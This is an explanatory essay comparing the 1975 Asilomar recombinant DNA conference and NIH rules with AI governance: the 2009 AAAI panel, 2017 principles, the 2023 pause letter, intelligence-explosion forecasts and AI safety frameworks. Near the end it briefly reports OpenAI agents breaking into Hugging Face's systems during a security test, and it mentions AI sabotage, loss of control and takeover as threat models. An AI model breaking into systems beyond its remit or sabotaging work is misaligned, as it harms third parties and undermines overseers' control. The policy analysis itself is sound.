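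Experts in infectious disease and epidemiology supported this view. Asilomar had been short of such experts, a weakness that Berg and his fellow organisers had admitted and that the workshop repaired. But the workshop produced only a judgement, and only about whether the strain could start an epidemic. A strain that cannot start an epidemic might still make a technician ill or pass its plasmid to a hardier gut bacterium before dying.

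By then several of the people who had raised the alarm were changing their minds. Roy Curtiss, who built the weakened strain chi-1776, had accepted the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine notes that he came to regard K12 experiments as harmless and called for looser rules. Signers of the Berg letter drafted a statement saying they had exaggerated the danger. They cited more than 250 investigations that had found no sign of harm, and argued that Congress did not need to legislate.

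That last step gives some reason for suspicion, since scientists who wanted to avoid a law clearly stood to benefit from reassuring evidence. Susan Wright's history of the controversy, *Molecular Politics*, discusses Falmouth and similar meetings at Bethesda and Ascot in a chapter on "the politics of risk assessment". But the scientists' conclusion could still be correct, and nobody at the time seems to have had a good explanation of how K12 would cause an epidemic.

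### The polyoma experiments

NIH scientists used polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours, to test whether foreign DNA in bacteria could harm an animal. Polyoma suited the test because it resembles SV40, the virus in Berg's abandoned experiment, and because researchers could give it to its natural host, which they could not do with a suspected human tumour virus.

Suppose that a bacterium carrying the virus's DNA breaks open inside an animal. The animal is then exposed to bare DNA without the protein shell that normally helps a virus enter cells. The NIH group therefore needed to know how infectious bare DNA was. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, gave it to mice in two ways:

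- When they injected it, the DNA could infect the mice, but it was between 10,000 and 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus. The average infective dose was between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a microgram.
- When they fed the mice microgram quantities, which is at least about a thousand times as much, none became infected.

The feeding result mattered most, because the original worry was about bacteria in the gut. Polyoma's DNA is about 5,300 base pairs long, so by a rough calculation the injected dose of a ten-thousandth of a microgram contained nearly 20 million copies. A thousand swallowed bacteria with a few dozen copies each would contain tens of thousands. They would have to multiply a great deal before they carried an infective dose, and even then the DNA would be in the gut, where much larger doses had had no effect. The group also put polyoma DNA into K12 and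 gave mice the live bacteria, which did not infect them.

These are measurements of the kind that Asilomar had lacked, but they concern one virus in one species, and they mostly test for infection rather than cancer. *Interrupting the early region of polyoma virus DNA enhances tumorigenicity* (1979) reports tumour tests in suckling hamsters, using viral DNA that researchers had cut with various restriction enzymes, the tools used to make recombinant DNA. DNA cut within the region that codes for one viral protein caused tumours markedly more often than uncut DNA did.

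That finding bears on an oddity in the 1976 rules, which required stricter containment for a cloned piece of SV40 than for the whole virus. A piece of a virus can apparently be more dangerous than the whole in at least one respect. The experiment shows that a fragment's hazard is hard to predict from the hazard of its source, yet the guidelines graded most experiments by source. It does not show that cloning polyoma would give anyone cancer, because the hamsters did not get their DNA from bacteria.

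### Loosening the rules

NIH began revising the guidelines before most of this evidence was published. The RAC drafted changes in the spring of 1977, and NIH published a first proposal that September and a second, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, in July 1978. It sent the second proposal to more than 2,500 interested people and received 170 responses. The health department's general counsel chaired a public hearing. On 22 December 1978 NIH issued the revised guidelines, which lowered the containment levels required for most experiments and exempted some experiments entirely.

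From then on anyone could propose a change, and NIH's director would decide on it after public comment and a vote by the RAC. In June 1981 responsibility for the decision passed to the director of NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. (Talbot, who describes the system approvingly, was that institute's deputy director.) NIH revised the guidelines about every three months, and the revisions nearly always made them less strict.

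Experiments with K12 benefited most from the revised guidelines. According to the National Library of Medicine's note to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, the guidelines greatly eased containment for K12 because scientists increasingly realised that these experiments did not pose the environmental hazards they had feared. In September 1979 the RAC went further and voted for a broad exemption. Fredrickson had listened to part of the debate from a separate audio room. Before deciding, he met with his own advisers and had the geneticist Susan Gottesman, who had been on the losing side, speak first. A safety specialist he consulted told him that the lowest containment level already provided all the essential protection for *E. coli*.

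Gottesman's main concern was one that MIT biologist Jonathan King had raised. If bacteria in a person's gut made a human protein, the immune system might learn to attack that protein and then attack the body's own tissues. This could happen without an epidemic or a virus, and neither the Falmouth consensus nor the polyoma experiments ruled it out.

Other critics made a similar complaint about the evidence as a whole, saying that the Falmouth participants had themselves raised important questions that nobody had yet answered. In *Nature* that December, Rosenberg and Simon disputed the reassuring reading of the polyoma results. Stuart Levy had found that supposedly disabled strains survived in people better than expected, and Curtiss, who had wanted looser rules for K12, wrote to NIH about the finding. It was awkward because the weakened strains had been the scientists' main safeguard against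 escape.

Talbot credits some of the scientific support for relaxing the rules to risk experiments that NIH paid for, but NIH did not propose a formal plan for assessing risks until April 1979, four months after its first big relaxation. It would have been more orderly to plan the tests, do them, and then change the rules. The critics showed that NIH had good evidence about epidemics and some evidence about one virus, but had relaxed the rules for a much wider range of work. They did not show that any particular K12 experiment was dangerous.

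### What a clean record can show

Talbot wrote in 1983 that researchers had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years without anyone demonstrating a hazard, and no one has demonstrated one since. How much this proves depends on what researchers actually did and on whether anyone would have noticed an accident.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose laboratories do 10,000 independent experiments of the same kind and none causes harm. If each experiment has a probability *p* of causing harm, the probability that all 10,000 go well is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.0003, or 0.03 per cent. If the rate were higher, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harm, so with 95 per cent confidence the rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

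A rate just under that limit is reassuring for one experiment, but it would produce nearly 300 accidents in a million experiments. A longer record gives a lower limit, but only for experiments like the ones people did. We can't infer the risk of working with botulinum toxin genes from ten thousand uneventful experiments with yeast DNA, and the guidelines kept those toxin genes out of almost every laboratory. A million clones also aren't a million independent trials when most of them live in the same strain of bacterium.

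The calculation also assumes that people would notice the harm. An outbreak near a laboratory would have been obvious, but people might have missed a few extra cancers among technicians twenty years later. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky as saying that there were no surveillance programmes to check whether the organisms infected laboratory workers.

And the record alone cannot separate rules that worked from rules that nobody needed. Suppose again that laboratories do 10,000 experiments, in two imaginary worlds:

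| | Harmless technique | Dangerous technique, good rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm per experiment without rules | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of harm per experiment with rules | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Accidents to expect without rules | 0 | 10 |
| Accidents to expect with rules | 0 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a clean record with rules | 100% | About 99% |

In the second world the rules prevent about ten accidents, but people there see almost exactly what people in the first world see. The record would therefore be only slight evidence for the first world over the second.

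The period after 1978 is more informative, because NIH removed many of the precautions. If containment had been preventing serious accidents in ordinary K12 work, they should have started to appear as it was relaxed, and there is no sign that they did. In 1995 Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. This is strong evidence that the 1976 rules for ordinary cloning were stricter than necessary, but much weaker evidence about the experiments that stayed restricted.

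Fredrickson wants people to judge the conference without mentioning the clean record or the enormous benefits of the research, because nobody at Asilomar could have known about either. He is right if the question is whether the participants decided sensibly with the information they had. But finding out whether the rules prevented harm requires looking at what happened afterwards.

### Watson's complaint

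James Watson objected that there was nothing for the rules to prevent. He voted against the organisers' statement at the end of the conference, and Fredrickson names Lederberg and Cohen among the others who did. Watson later said that for a couple of years he "just thought about regulations, not about science".

The complaint combines two claims, that the alarm had no basis and that it cost a lot. The first claim looks much stronger now than it did in 1974, but it does not depend entirely on hindsight. In September of that year the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that bacteria in the human gut must be exchanging DNA all the time. He reasoned that any new combination that gave bacteria an advantage in nature would already be widespread. Bacteria from the laboratory would therefore lose out to their competitors, and only the people working with them would be at risk. The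 virologist Renato Dulbecco also argued that viruses joined to bacterial DNA needed no more care than ordinary tumour viruses.

Both seem to have been largely right. But Davis's argument has gaps. A resistant bacterium has an advantage in a person taking antibiotics, and a bacterium can injure someone without ever becoming common. The scientists' correspondence shows how unsettled the matter was. Ananda Chakrabarty of General Electric wanted to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, which might have let people get more food from plants. Curtiss replied, then changed his mind four days later and outlined two hazards. If the bacteria spread, they might destroy the roughage that bowels need and so cause disease. Nobody had data on this, and a reasonable person could have called it either a serious risk or science fiction.

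Grace points out that the scientists who urged caution did not necessarily think disaster was likely, which Watson's supporters tend to miss. A small chance of a very large harm can justify a delay, so the absence of harm afterward doesn't show that the delay was a mistake. Biologists still disagree about whether the scientists should have known in 1975 that the chance was tiny, and Grace leaves the question open.

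The second claim is harder to assess. The delay was real for Watson's laboratory and others that needed special facilities, and some treatments may have arrived later as a result. But the guidelines also had a benefit that did not depend on the hazard being real. Many biochemists had entered the field without training in microbiology, and Berg recalled that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pouring gallons of bacterial culture down the laboratory drain. The guidelines made such people learn safer habits, which also protected them from natural pathogens. A short course could have taught them these habits with less disruption, but nobody had required them to take one.

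Cohen thought the atmosphere at Asilomar had frightened dissenters into silence, and he compared it to a witch hunt. If he was right, the near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of what the participants believed than it appears. But Watson, Lederberg and Cohen himself openly voted no, and there is no way to count the people who wanted to but did not.

### Grace's case study

With AI in mind, Grace wanted to know whether Asilomar was a good example of people preparing early for a new kind of risk. She asked Alexander Berger of the charity evaluator GiveWell why efforts to prepare for AI risk looked unpromising to him, and turned his answers into six features to look for in the Asilomar case.

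| Feature | What Grace found at Asilomar |
|---|---|
| The risk is new | Partly: the organisms were new, but people had dealt with dangerous microbes before |
| Few eminent scientists are worried | No: many were, and they led the effort |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes: it drew on several disciplines and a lot of speculation |
| The remedy is useful only against this risk | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety |
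| There is little chance to learn from mistakes | Yes: nobody could recall an organism that had escaped and spread |
| People act fifteen years or more ahead | No |

The last row most weakens the case for citing Asilomar as an example of foresight. Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, because the experiments already possible kept them busy. Berg remembered discussion of the distant future, but only of its benefits, such as crops that would need no fertiliser. Baltimore knew of nobody who had foreseen the technique itself. The scientists deserve credit for reacting quickly to a hazard they already faced, but that is a different skill from foresight.

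Grace judges the conference's immediate aims separately from its ultimate aim of averting a disaster. The conference largely met the immediate aims, but there seems to have been no disaster to avert.

She then asks what would have happened if the danger had been real. The precautions would probably have helped somewhat, though less than people believed, because the weakened bacteria were hardier than they seemed. How much that help matters depends on the harm. Suppose organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the chance of an outbreak. The rules halve the problem if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but only delay the disaster by about a month if it destroys civilisation.

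Grace is less sure that the scientists would have stopped if the experiments had looked much worse. They had banned a few experiments and could have moved others into higher grades. But many wanted to keep working and keep regulators out, and some thought nobody should ever restrict science. Berg, Watson and Singer had all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have rationalised away his concerns if his own research had been at stake.

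Much of her evidence comes from interviews with Berg and Baltimore forty years after the conference, which both had reason to remember favorably. Their testimony about the short horizon is probably reliable, because it does not flatter them, but their claim that everyone obeyed the rules needs more caution. The scientists at Asilomar accepted a short pause and some expensive precautions, but the risk turned out to be too small to test whether they would have given up the research.

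## How did Asilomar become a model for AI researchers?

Well before AI researchers borrowed the approach of the 1975 conference, some of its organisers had come to doubt that it should be reused. In 2000 Alexander Capron, a law professor who had attended the conference, organised a follow-up meeting to ask whether the approach still suited new technologies. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that the participants, including many of the original organisers, thought it did not. Opinions on biotechnology had polarised, and promises of containment had not reassured people about genetically modified food. Companies had also invested so much money in genetics that scientists no longer seemed impartial.

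Researchers in other fields, including geoengineering, synthetic biology and gene editing, kept using the model anyway. AI researchers even met at Asilomar itself, in 2009 and again in 2017.

### The 2009 panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. He commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The panel met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009, after several months of emails and phone calls. AAAI lists 25 panellists, including the two chairs, and 19 of them appear in the group photograph from the meeting.

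Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, called Asilomar "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked its association with scientists taking responsibility for their work, and hoped to write a report as crisp and digestible as the 1975 report, but wrote that "the symbolism stops there". The biologists had faced a sudden new technique and a moratorium, while AI had progressed gradually, at a pace many people in the field found rather disappointing.

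The alarm in 2009 also came mostly from outsiders, while specialists offered reassurance, whereas in 1974 specialists had warned a public that knew nothing about plasmids.

One of the panel's three subgroups examined the outsiders' fears. The main one was an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, which then design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good had put forward the idea in the 1960s. The panellists were generally sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some wanted research to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, and the panellists generally supported developing better ways to check how complex systems will behave. But the subgroup also proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

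The panellists did take up more immediate hazards, including threats to privacy, unclear liability when an autonomous system does something costly, machines that appear to care about people, and malicious software that studies its victims. The chairs knew of nobody who had yet used AI for such software, but the panel still favoured research on defences. The panellists were therefore willing to prepare for a harm that nobody had observed, at least when it resembled a familiar one, such as a computer virus.

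Horvitz and Selman mention scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable about the long term but do not explain them. They also do not say over what period the radical outcomes were unlikely, although "unlikely within ten years" and "unlikely within a century" are very different claims. Six panellists presented highlights that July in Pasadena, according to the programme of IJCAI (2009), an international AI conference. A final report seems never to have appeared, and Horvitz and Selman (2012) still called the text interim when they reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*.

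The panel led to a longer study, which Stanford agreed to host in 2014 and which would assess AI's effects on people every five years for a century. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, suggests 18 topics, and this time loss of control is a separate topic. He remains cautious, writing that people's anxieties need an answer "even if they are unwarranted". Under another heading, he asks whether such anxiety might slow or stop important research.

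In *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel saw no great urgency and that its members found the outside warnings alarmist. By Selman's account, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently about five years later, mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear.

Selman also explains why the 1975 remedy would not transfer easily to AI. Biologists could contain or ban particular experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but would find it much harder to restrict underlying technologies such as face recognition, which already existed, and autonomous control, which self-driving cars need. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them, an approach closer to Brenner's weakened bacteria than to sealing off the laboratory.

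### The intelligence explosion in 2026

In September 2026 Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith of the University of Toronto, another member of the 2009 panel, co-authored a paper that treats an intelligence explosion as an urgent problem for governments. Their 20 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, says that Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity.

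In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They have evidence that nobody had in 2009. For example, Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.

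They also offer some of the precision that panellists had asked for. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Better software gives a company more or better automated researchers, which improve the software again, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A quantity called *r* measures which effect is stronger. Progress fades if *r* is below 1 and speeds up if it is above 1, with each doubling in software quality taking less time than the one before.

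Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At the average of the underlying figures, each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as at the start.

This forecast is very uncertain. For two of the three areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1, and the calculation leaves out possible shortages of data or of computing power for experiments. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Still, better measurements could show the forecast to be wrong, while the 2009 reassurance is hard to disprove because it gave no date.

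Only two of the 25 panellists signed the 2026 paper, and the 2009 report gives the panel's overall opinion without saying who held it, so comparing the two documents can't fully show how the same experts' views changed. The panel's scepticism may also have been sensible, given that AI systems at the time could barely interpret images. Its proposal to reassure the public is harder to defend, because the panel treated a judgement about the state of the field as if it settled the longer-term question.

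The biologists, by contrast, had grown less worried, and NIH could relax the rules it had written. The 2009 panel wrote no rules, so when two of its members came to regard the hazard as serious, there were none to tighten. They had to ask governments to start with basic steps, such as finding out how far companies had automated AI research.

### Twenty-three principles

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 by academics and technology entrepreneurs, organised the second AI meeting at Asilomar in January 2017. The invitation-only meeting was called Beneficial AI. According to the institute, a two-day workshop for its grant recipients was followed by a conference of two and a half days. Some participants were therefore presumably receiving money from the organisation whose draft they were about to judge.

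Blue and Hogan put attendance at over 1,000, which seems far too high for an invitation-only event where participants did much of the drafting in small groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) lists Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, Sam Altman, who had co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic. Philosophers also attended, including Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence.

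Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains how the principles came about:

1. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, made a long list of opinions about how to manage it, and condensed this into draft principles.
2. They surveyed the invited participants before the conference and revised the list substantially.
3. Small groups discussed it at Asilomar, adding some principles and rewriting others, sometimes in several competing versions.
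4. The organisers asked all the participants which versions they supported, and kept only those with the support of at least 90 per cent.

As in 1975, the organisers wrote the first draft and chose who voted on it. But the 90 per cent rule was much stricter than a show of hands. If 100 people vote, 11 of them can remove any principle by withholding support. By contrast, the 2025 biotechnology summit published any statement that a tenth of its participants endorsed. A high threshold shows that support is broad, but it also favours ambiguous wording.

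One principle is that, since there is no consensus, people should avoid "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Two of its signatories disagreed about the hazard behind it. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it because he opposes unjustified assumptions of any kind, but it bothered him that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried more about job losses and about terrorists using AI.

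The principles fall under three headings: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. They cover far more than the biologists did in 1975, when neither weapons nor profits were on the agenda. Under the principles, highly autonomous systems should have goals that align with human values, people should control the data they generate, prosperity should be shared, and an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided.

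The principles are not binding. The Future of Life Institute has collected signatures from 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people, but signing is voluntary and no agency made following the principles a condition of its grants. They also contain little that a developer could comply with. Blue and Hogan call many of them vague and inconsistent, and point out that the one on personal data covers what users generate but not what others collect about them. A biologist in 1976 could look up mouse DNA and find the kind of laboratory it required, whereas a company that reads that advanced AI deserves "commensurate care and resources" still has to decide how much care that is.

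### Academics and futurists

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, attended the 2017 meeting. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) remembers three main groups there: people from the technology industry, academic AI researchers like himself, and futurists. He had just sat down when the woman next to him took him aback by asking when he thought the intelligence explosion would happen. He explains that academics disliked such speculation and preferred rigorous results, because earlier researchers had damaged the field's reputation by promising too much.

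This is one man's memory of an event nearly ten years earlier, but it fits Weld's comment and helps explain the 2009 panel. Academics had reasons to avoid the subject that were unrelated to how likely an explosion was.

By 2026 Conitzer found the groups harder to tell apart. That October, at an event of the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, he joined a working group on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors. The group's task was to list the conditions under which starting that process would make sense. One person declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions ranging from fixing weaknesses in computer security to making sure that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

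Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people imagined different outcomes. Some had in mind a stronger version of today's AI, some expected machines that act independently in the physical world, and some expected machines whose thinking humans could not follow. Conitzer's group therefore had no common accident to assess. The biologists of 1975 disagreed about probabilities, but they largely shared a picture of the accident, in which a bacterium leaves the laboratory and somebody falls ill, and this let them match precautions to risks.

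### The request for a pause

In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months and to use the time to develop safety protocols with experts. According to Blue and Hogan, the institute cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles in the letter, in particular the one about care and resources, and complained that nobody was planning for advanced AI on that scale. The institute had organised the 2017 conference that produced the principles, and it was now in effect saying that AI developers had not lived up to one of the main ones.

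More than 30,000 people signed the letter, compared with 11 for the Berg letter, but no leading developer paused for six months. By September 2026 OpenAI had reached GPT-6.

Several differences from 1974 help to explain this. Some who signed the Berg letter could do the experiments themselves and were giving up their own work as well as asking others to wait. Most of those who signed in 2023 had no large model to stop training. The biologists also asked for the pause before meeting to decide how to end it, so they had a reason to agree and a deadline. The participants at Asilomar in 2017 had no pause to lift. Competing companies also had far more money at stake than the laboratories of 1974, which led Blue and Hogan to rate the chances of a real moratorium as "slim to none".

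Some critics also rejected the letter's account of the danger. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier written a well-known critique of large language models, called it misleading fear-mongering. They argued that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for the systems. They also objected to the letter's hope that a pause would "give society a chance to adapt", because it left the public with no part in deciding what to build.

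The letter did better as publicity. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, later said it was partly meant to let people talk openly about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Two months after the letter appeared, Altman, Hinton and Bengio were among the signers of a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It is unclear how much the letter contributed to this, since GPT-4 itself had alarmed people.

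The institute has since asked for more than voluntary restraint. In 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In February 2026 Tegmark said that people's safety should not depend on "a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write the limits into law. Meanwhile, the companies had begun to publish their own safety frameworks.

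### Did the 2017 meeting repeat the faults of 1975?

Gwendolyn Blue and Mél Hogan, two Canadian scholars, argue that the institute's conference, principles and pause letter copied the worst features of the 1975 conference. They write that the process gave the public almost no say, strengthened the industry's hold over the rules for AI, and promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a central moral priority.

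The charge about the public is the best supported. The institute chose the participants, and people outside could read the principles but not vote on them. Blue and Hogan name several prominent critics of the industry who were absent, including Gebru, Bender and Joy Buolamwini. The meeting was also less open than they suggest. The institute says it posted only the talks whose speakers agreed, whereas Blue and Hogan say all the talks are online. In 1975, by contrast, reporters could describe anything they had heard once the meeting ended.

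But two of the usual complaints about the 1975 conference do not fit the 2017 one. The biologists set questions of value aside, whereas the 2017 participants adopted a group of principles on ethics and values. They also heard from people in other fields. One participant told the Future of Life Institute that his favourite speakers included the economist Jeffrey Sachs and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation. Blue and Hogan say that the conference did not represent perspectives that account for disadvantages of race, gender and class. That is probably too strong, given that Romero spoke there. It is unclear whether he changed any of the principles, because the institute's account of the drafting does not record who proposed what.

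On longtermism, Blue and Hogan find opposite faults in the two groups. They say the scientists of 1975 kept to risks they understood, such as laboratory accidents, while the AI researchers dwelt on speculative dangers and played down documented harms such as surveillance, racist and sexist systems, and environmental damage. But the principles also cover weapons, privacy and the distribution of wealth, none of which is a distant concern, and Blue and Hogan do not show that attention to one kind of harm reduced effort on another. The intelligence explosion has also become a less remote subject since they wrote, though that does not help the people whom existing systems harm.

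The charge about industry depends mostly on who took part. Blue and Hogan contrast the publicly funded scientists of 1975 with the wealthy people and institutions behind the 2017 meeting, all of whom, they say, had a financial interest in AI. This somewhat overstates the difference, because Stanford had already applied for its patent on gene cloning when Cohen attended Asilomar. Blue and Hogan also quote Berg's 2008 warning that once corporate scientists begin to dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for his approach. By that standard, AI was poorly suited to the approach even in 2017, when people from the technology industry were one of the three main groups Conitzer noticed.

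That still leaves open what the industry gained. The principles could have helped companies look responsible and so delay regulation, as critics say ethics statements do in general. But Blue and Hogan do not identify any law the principles delayed or any decision the principles handed to a company. The principles were so loose that AI developers would have had about as much freedom without them.

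## How do AI developers define hazards today, and how far does this resemble Asilomar?

The 2017 principles called for AI developers to take care but didn't specify how much. Companies have since written more specific rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, OpenAI followed three months later, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. Each set is a *safety framework*, in which a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

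### From a named hazard to a safeguard

All three frameworks work in roughly the same way. The company names a kind of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and sets a *capability threshold*, which describes an ability that would let a model seriously help someone cause it. Staff test new models and judge whether they have reached the threshold. If a model has, the company's own rules call for stronger safeguards before release, and sometimes before further training. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a post explaining a rewrite of its framework, calls these "if-then" commitments. They closely resemble the biologists' 1975 rule that containment should match the estimated risk.

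The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, cover four dangers:

- models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
- models that could replace the rare experts whom a team would need to develop new ones;
- AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by those systems could make a later global catastrophe much more likely;
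- AI that could replace whole teams of leading researchers or make their work much faster, above all in AI research itself.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts abilities into three categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

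The companies' lists of hazards only partly overlap. Hacking is one of OpenAI's main categories, and a model with exceptional hacking skill could reach the top of OpenAI's scale. Anthropic has no capability threshold for hacking, although it tests its models' hacking skills and limits who can use them. In 1976, by contrast, shotgun experiments with mouse DNA needed the same containment, P3 + EK2, in every laboratory that NIH funded.

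### Claude Opus 5.5, between two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and in September 2026 it placed its new model Claude Opus 5.5 between them. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it by letting a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

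Anthropic reports on its transparency site that Opus 5.5 does not reach the higher threshold. Three weeks earlier, it had reached the same conclusion about a related model, Mythos 5.1, though its *System Card* (2026) for that model reports "some uncertainty" about the conclusion.

The verdict determines the safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. For CB-2, it would apply protections at least as strong to more uses, identify the most worrying specific threats, and advise governments on detecting them early.

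Part of the evidence comes from exercises in which specialists work with a model for 16 hours. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on a model that Anthropic released in November, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 8.4 working days to reproduce the submissions without Opus 5.5, and 15 days without Mythos 5.2. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how original its ideas were.

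The models save experts a lot of time but have poor judgement, so the CB-2 verdict is plausible, and Mowshowitz accepts it for Mythos 5.2. He also asks what higher number would have changed the verdict, which Anthropic has not made clear. The biologists' EK2 limit of one cell in 100 million was somewhat arbitrary, but it set a test that a bacterium could fail. Nobody has stated how many working days a model must save before it counts as having replaced a specialist.

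Anthropic's staff ran the assessment. Under the policy, the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the rules, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. An outsider who doubted the conclusion could read the published results but would struggle to repeat the tests, because the public version of the model has filters that block dangerous biology questions.

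### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. The *Preparedness Framework* defines a Critical model as one that can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

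On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, described Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later and reserved the most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

The Critical level mattered because it extended the rules to training and testing. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A framework for released products only would not have covered an accident like that. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

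An internal group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a model needs, and the company's top management decides. Outsiders therefore had no more say than in Anthropic's case. But the decision cost OpenAI time and restricted its product, so it is hard to explain as simple self-interest. (A cynic might reply that a model too dangerous to release in full is also good advertising.)

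The companies also treated doubt differently. OpenAI issued a warning because it could not rule the danger out. Anthropic was unsure about CB-2 but decided its model had not reached it. OpenAI's announcement is closer to Callahan's advice to NIH to favour the "worriers", though Anthropic has been just as cautious on other occasions. In May 2025, for example, it introduced stronger safeguards against biological weapons without being certain that any model needed them.

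### The two methods compared

| | Biologists, 1975–76 | AI developers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard classes | Mostly by the source of the foreign DNA; NIH applied one scale to all the work it funded | By what a model can do; each company writes its own list |
| Evidence | Few data on harm; survival tests on weakened bacteria, analogy and votes | Many tests of models and trials with experts; judgement about what the results mean |
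| Matching safeguard | A specified laboratory and a specified host | Filters, limits on access, security and monitoring |
| Forbidden work | Dangerous pathogens, potent toxin genes, deliberate release and a few other kinds | No permanent ban; companies may delay a model until they think the safeguards are adequate |
| Who decides | The researcher makes an estimate; a university committee and an NIH panel review it | Company executives, advised by their own staff |
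| Who may revise | NIH, with public comment from the end of 1978 | The company; at Anthropic the board approves changes |

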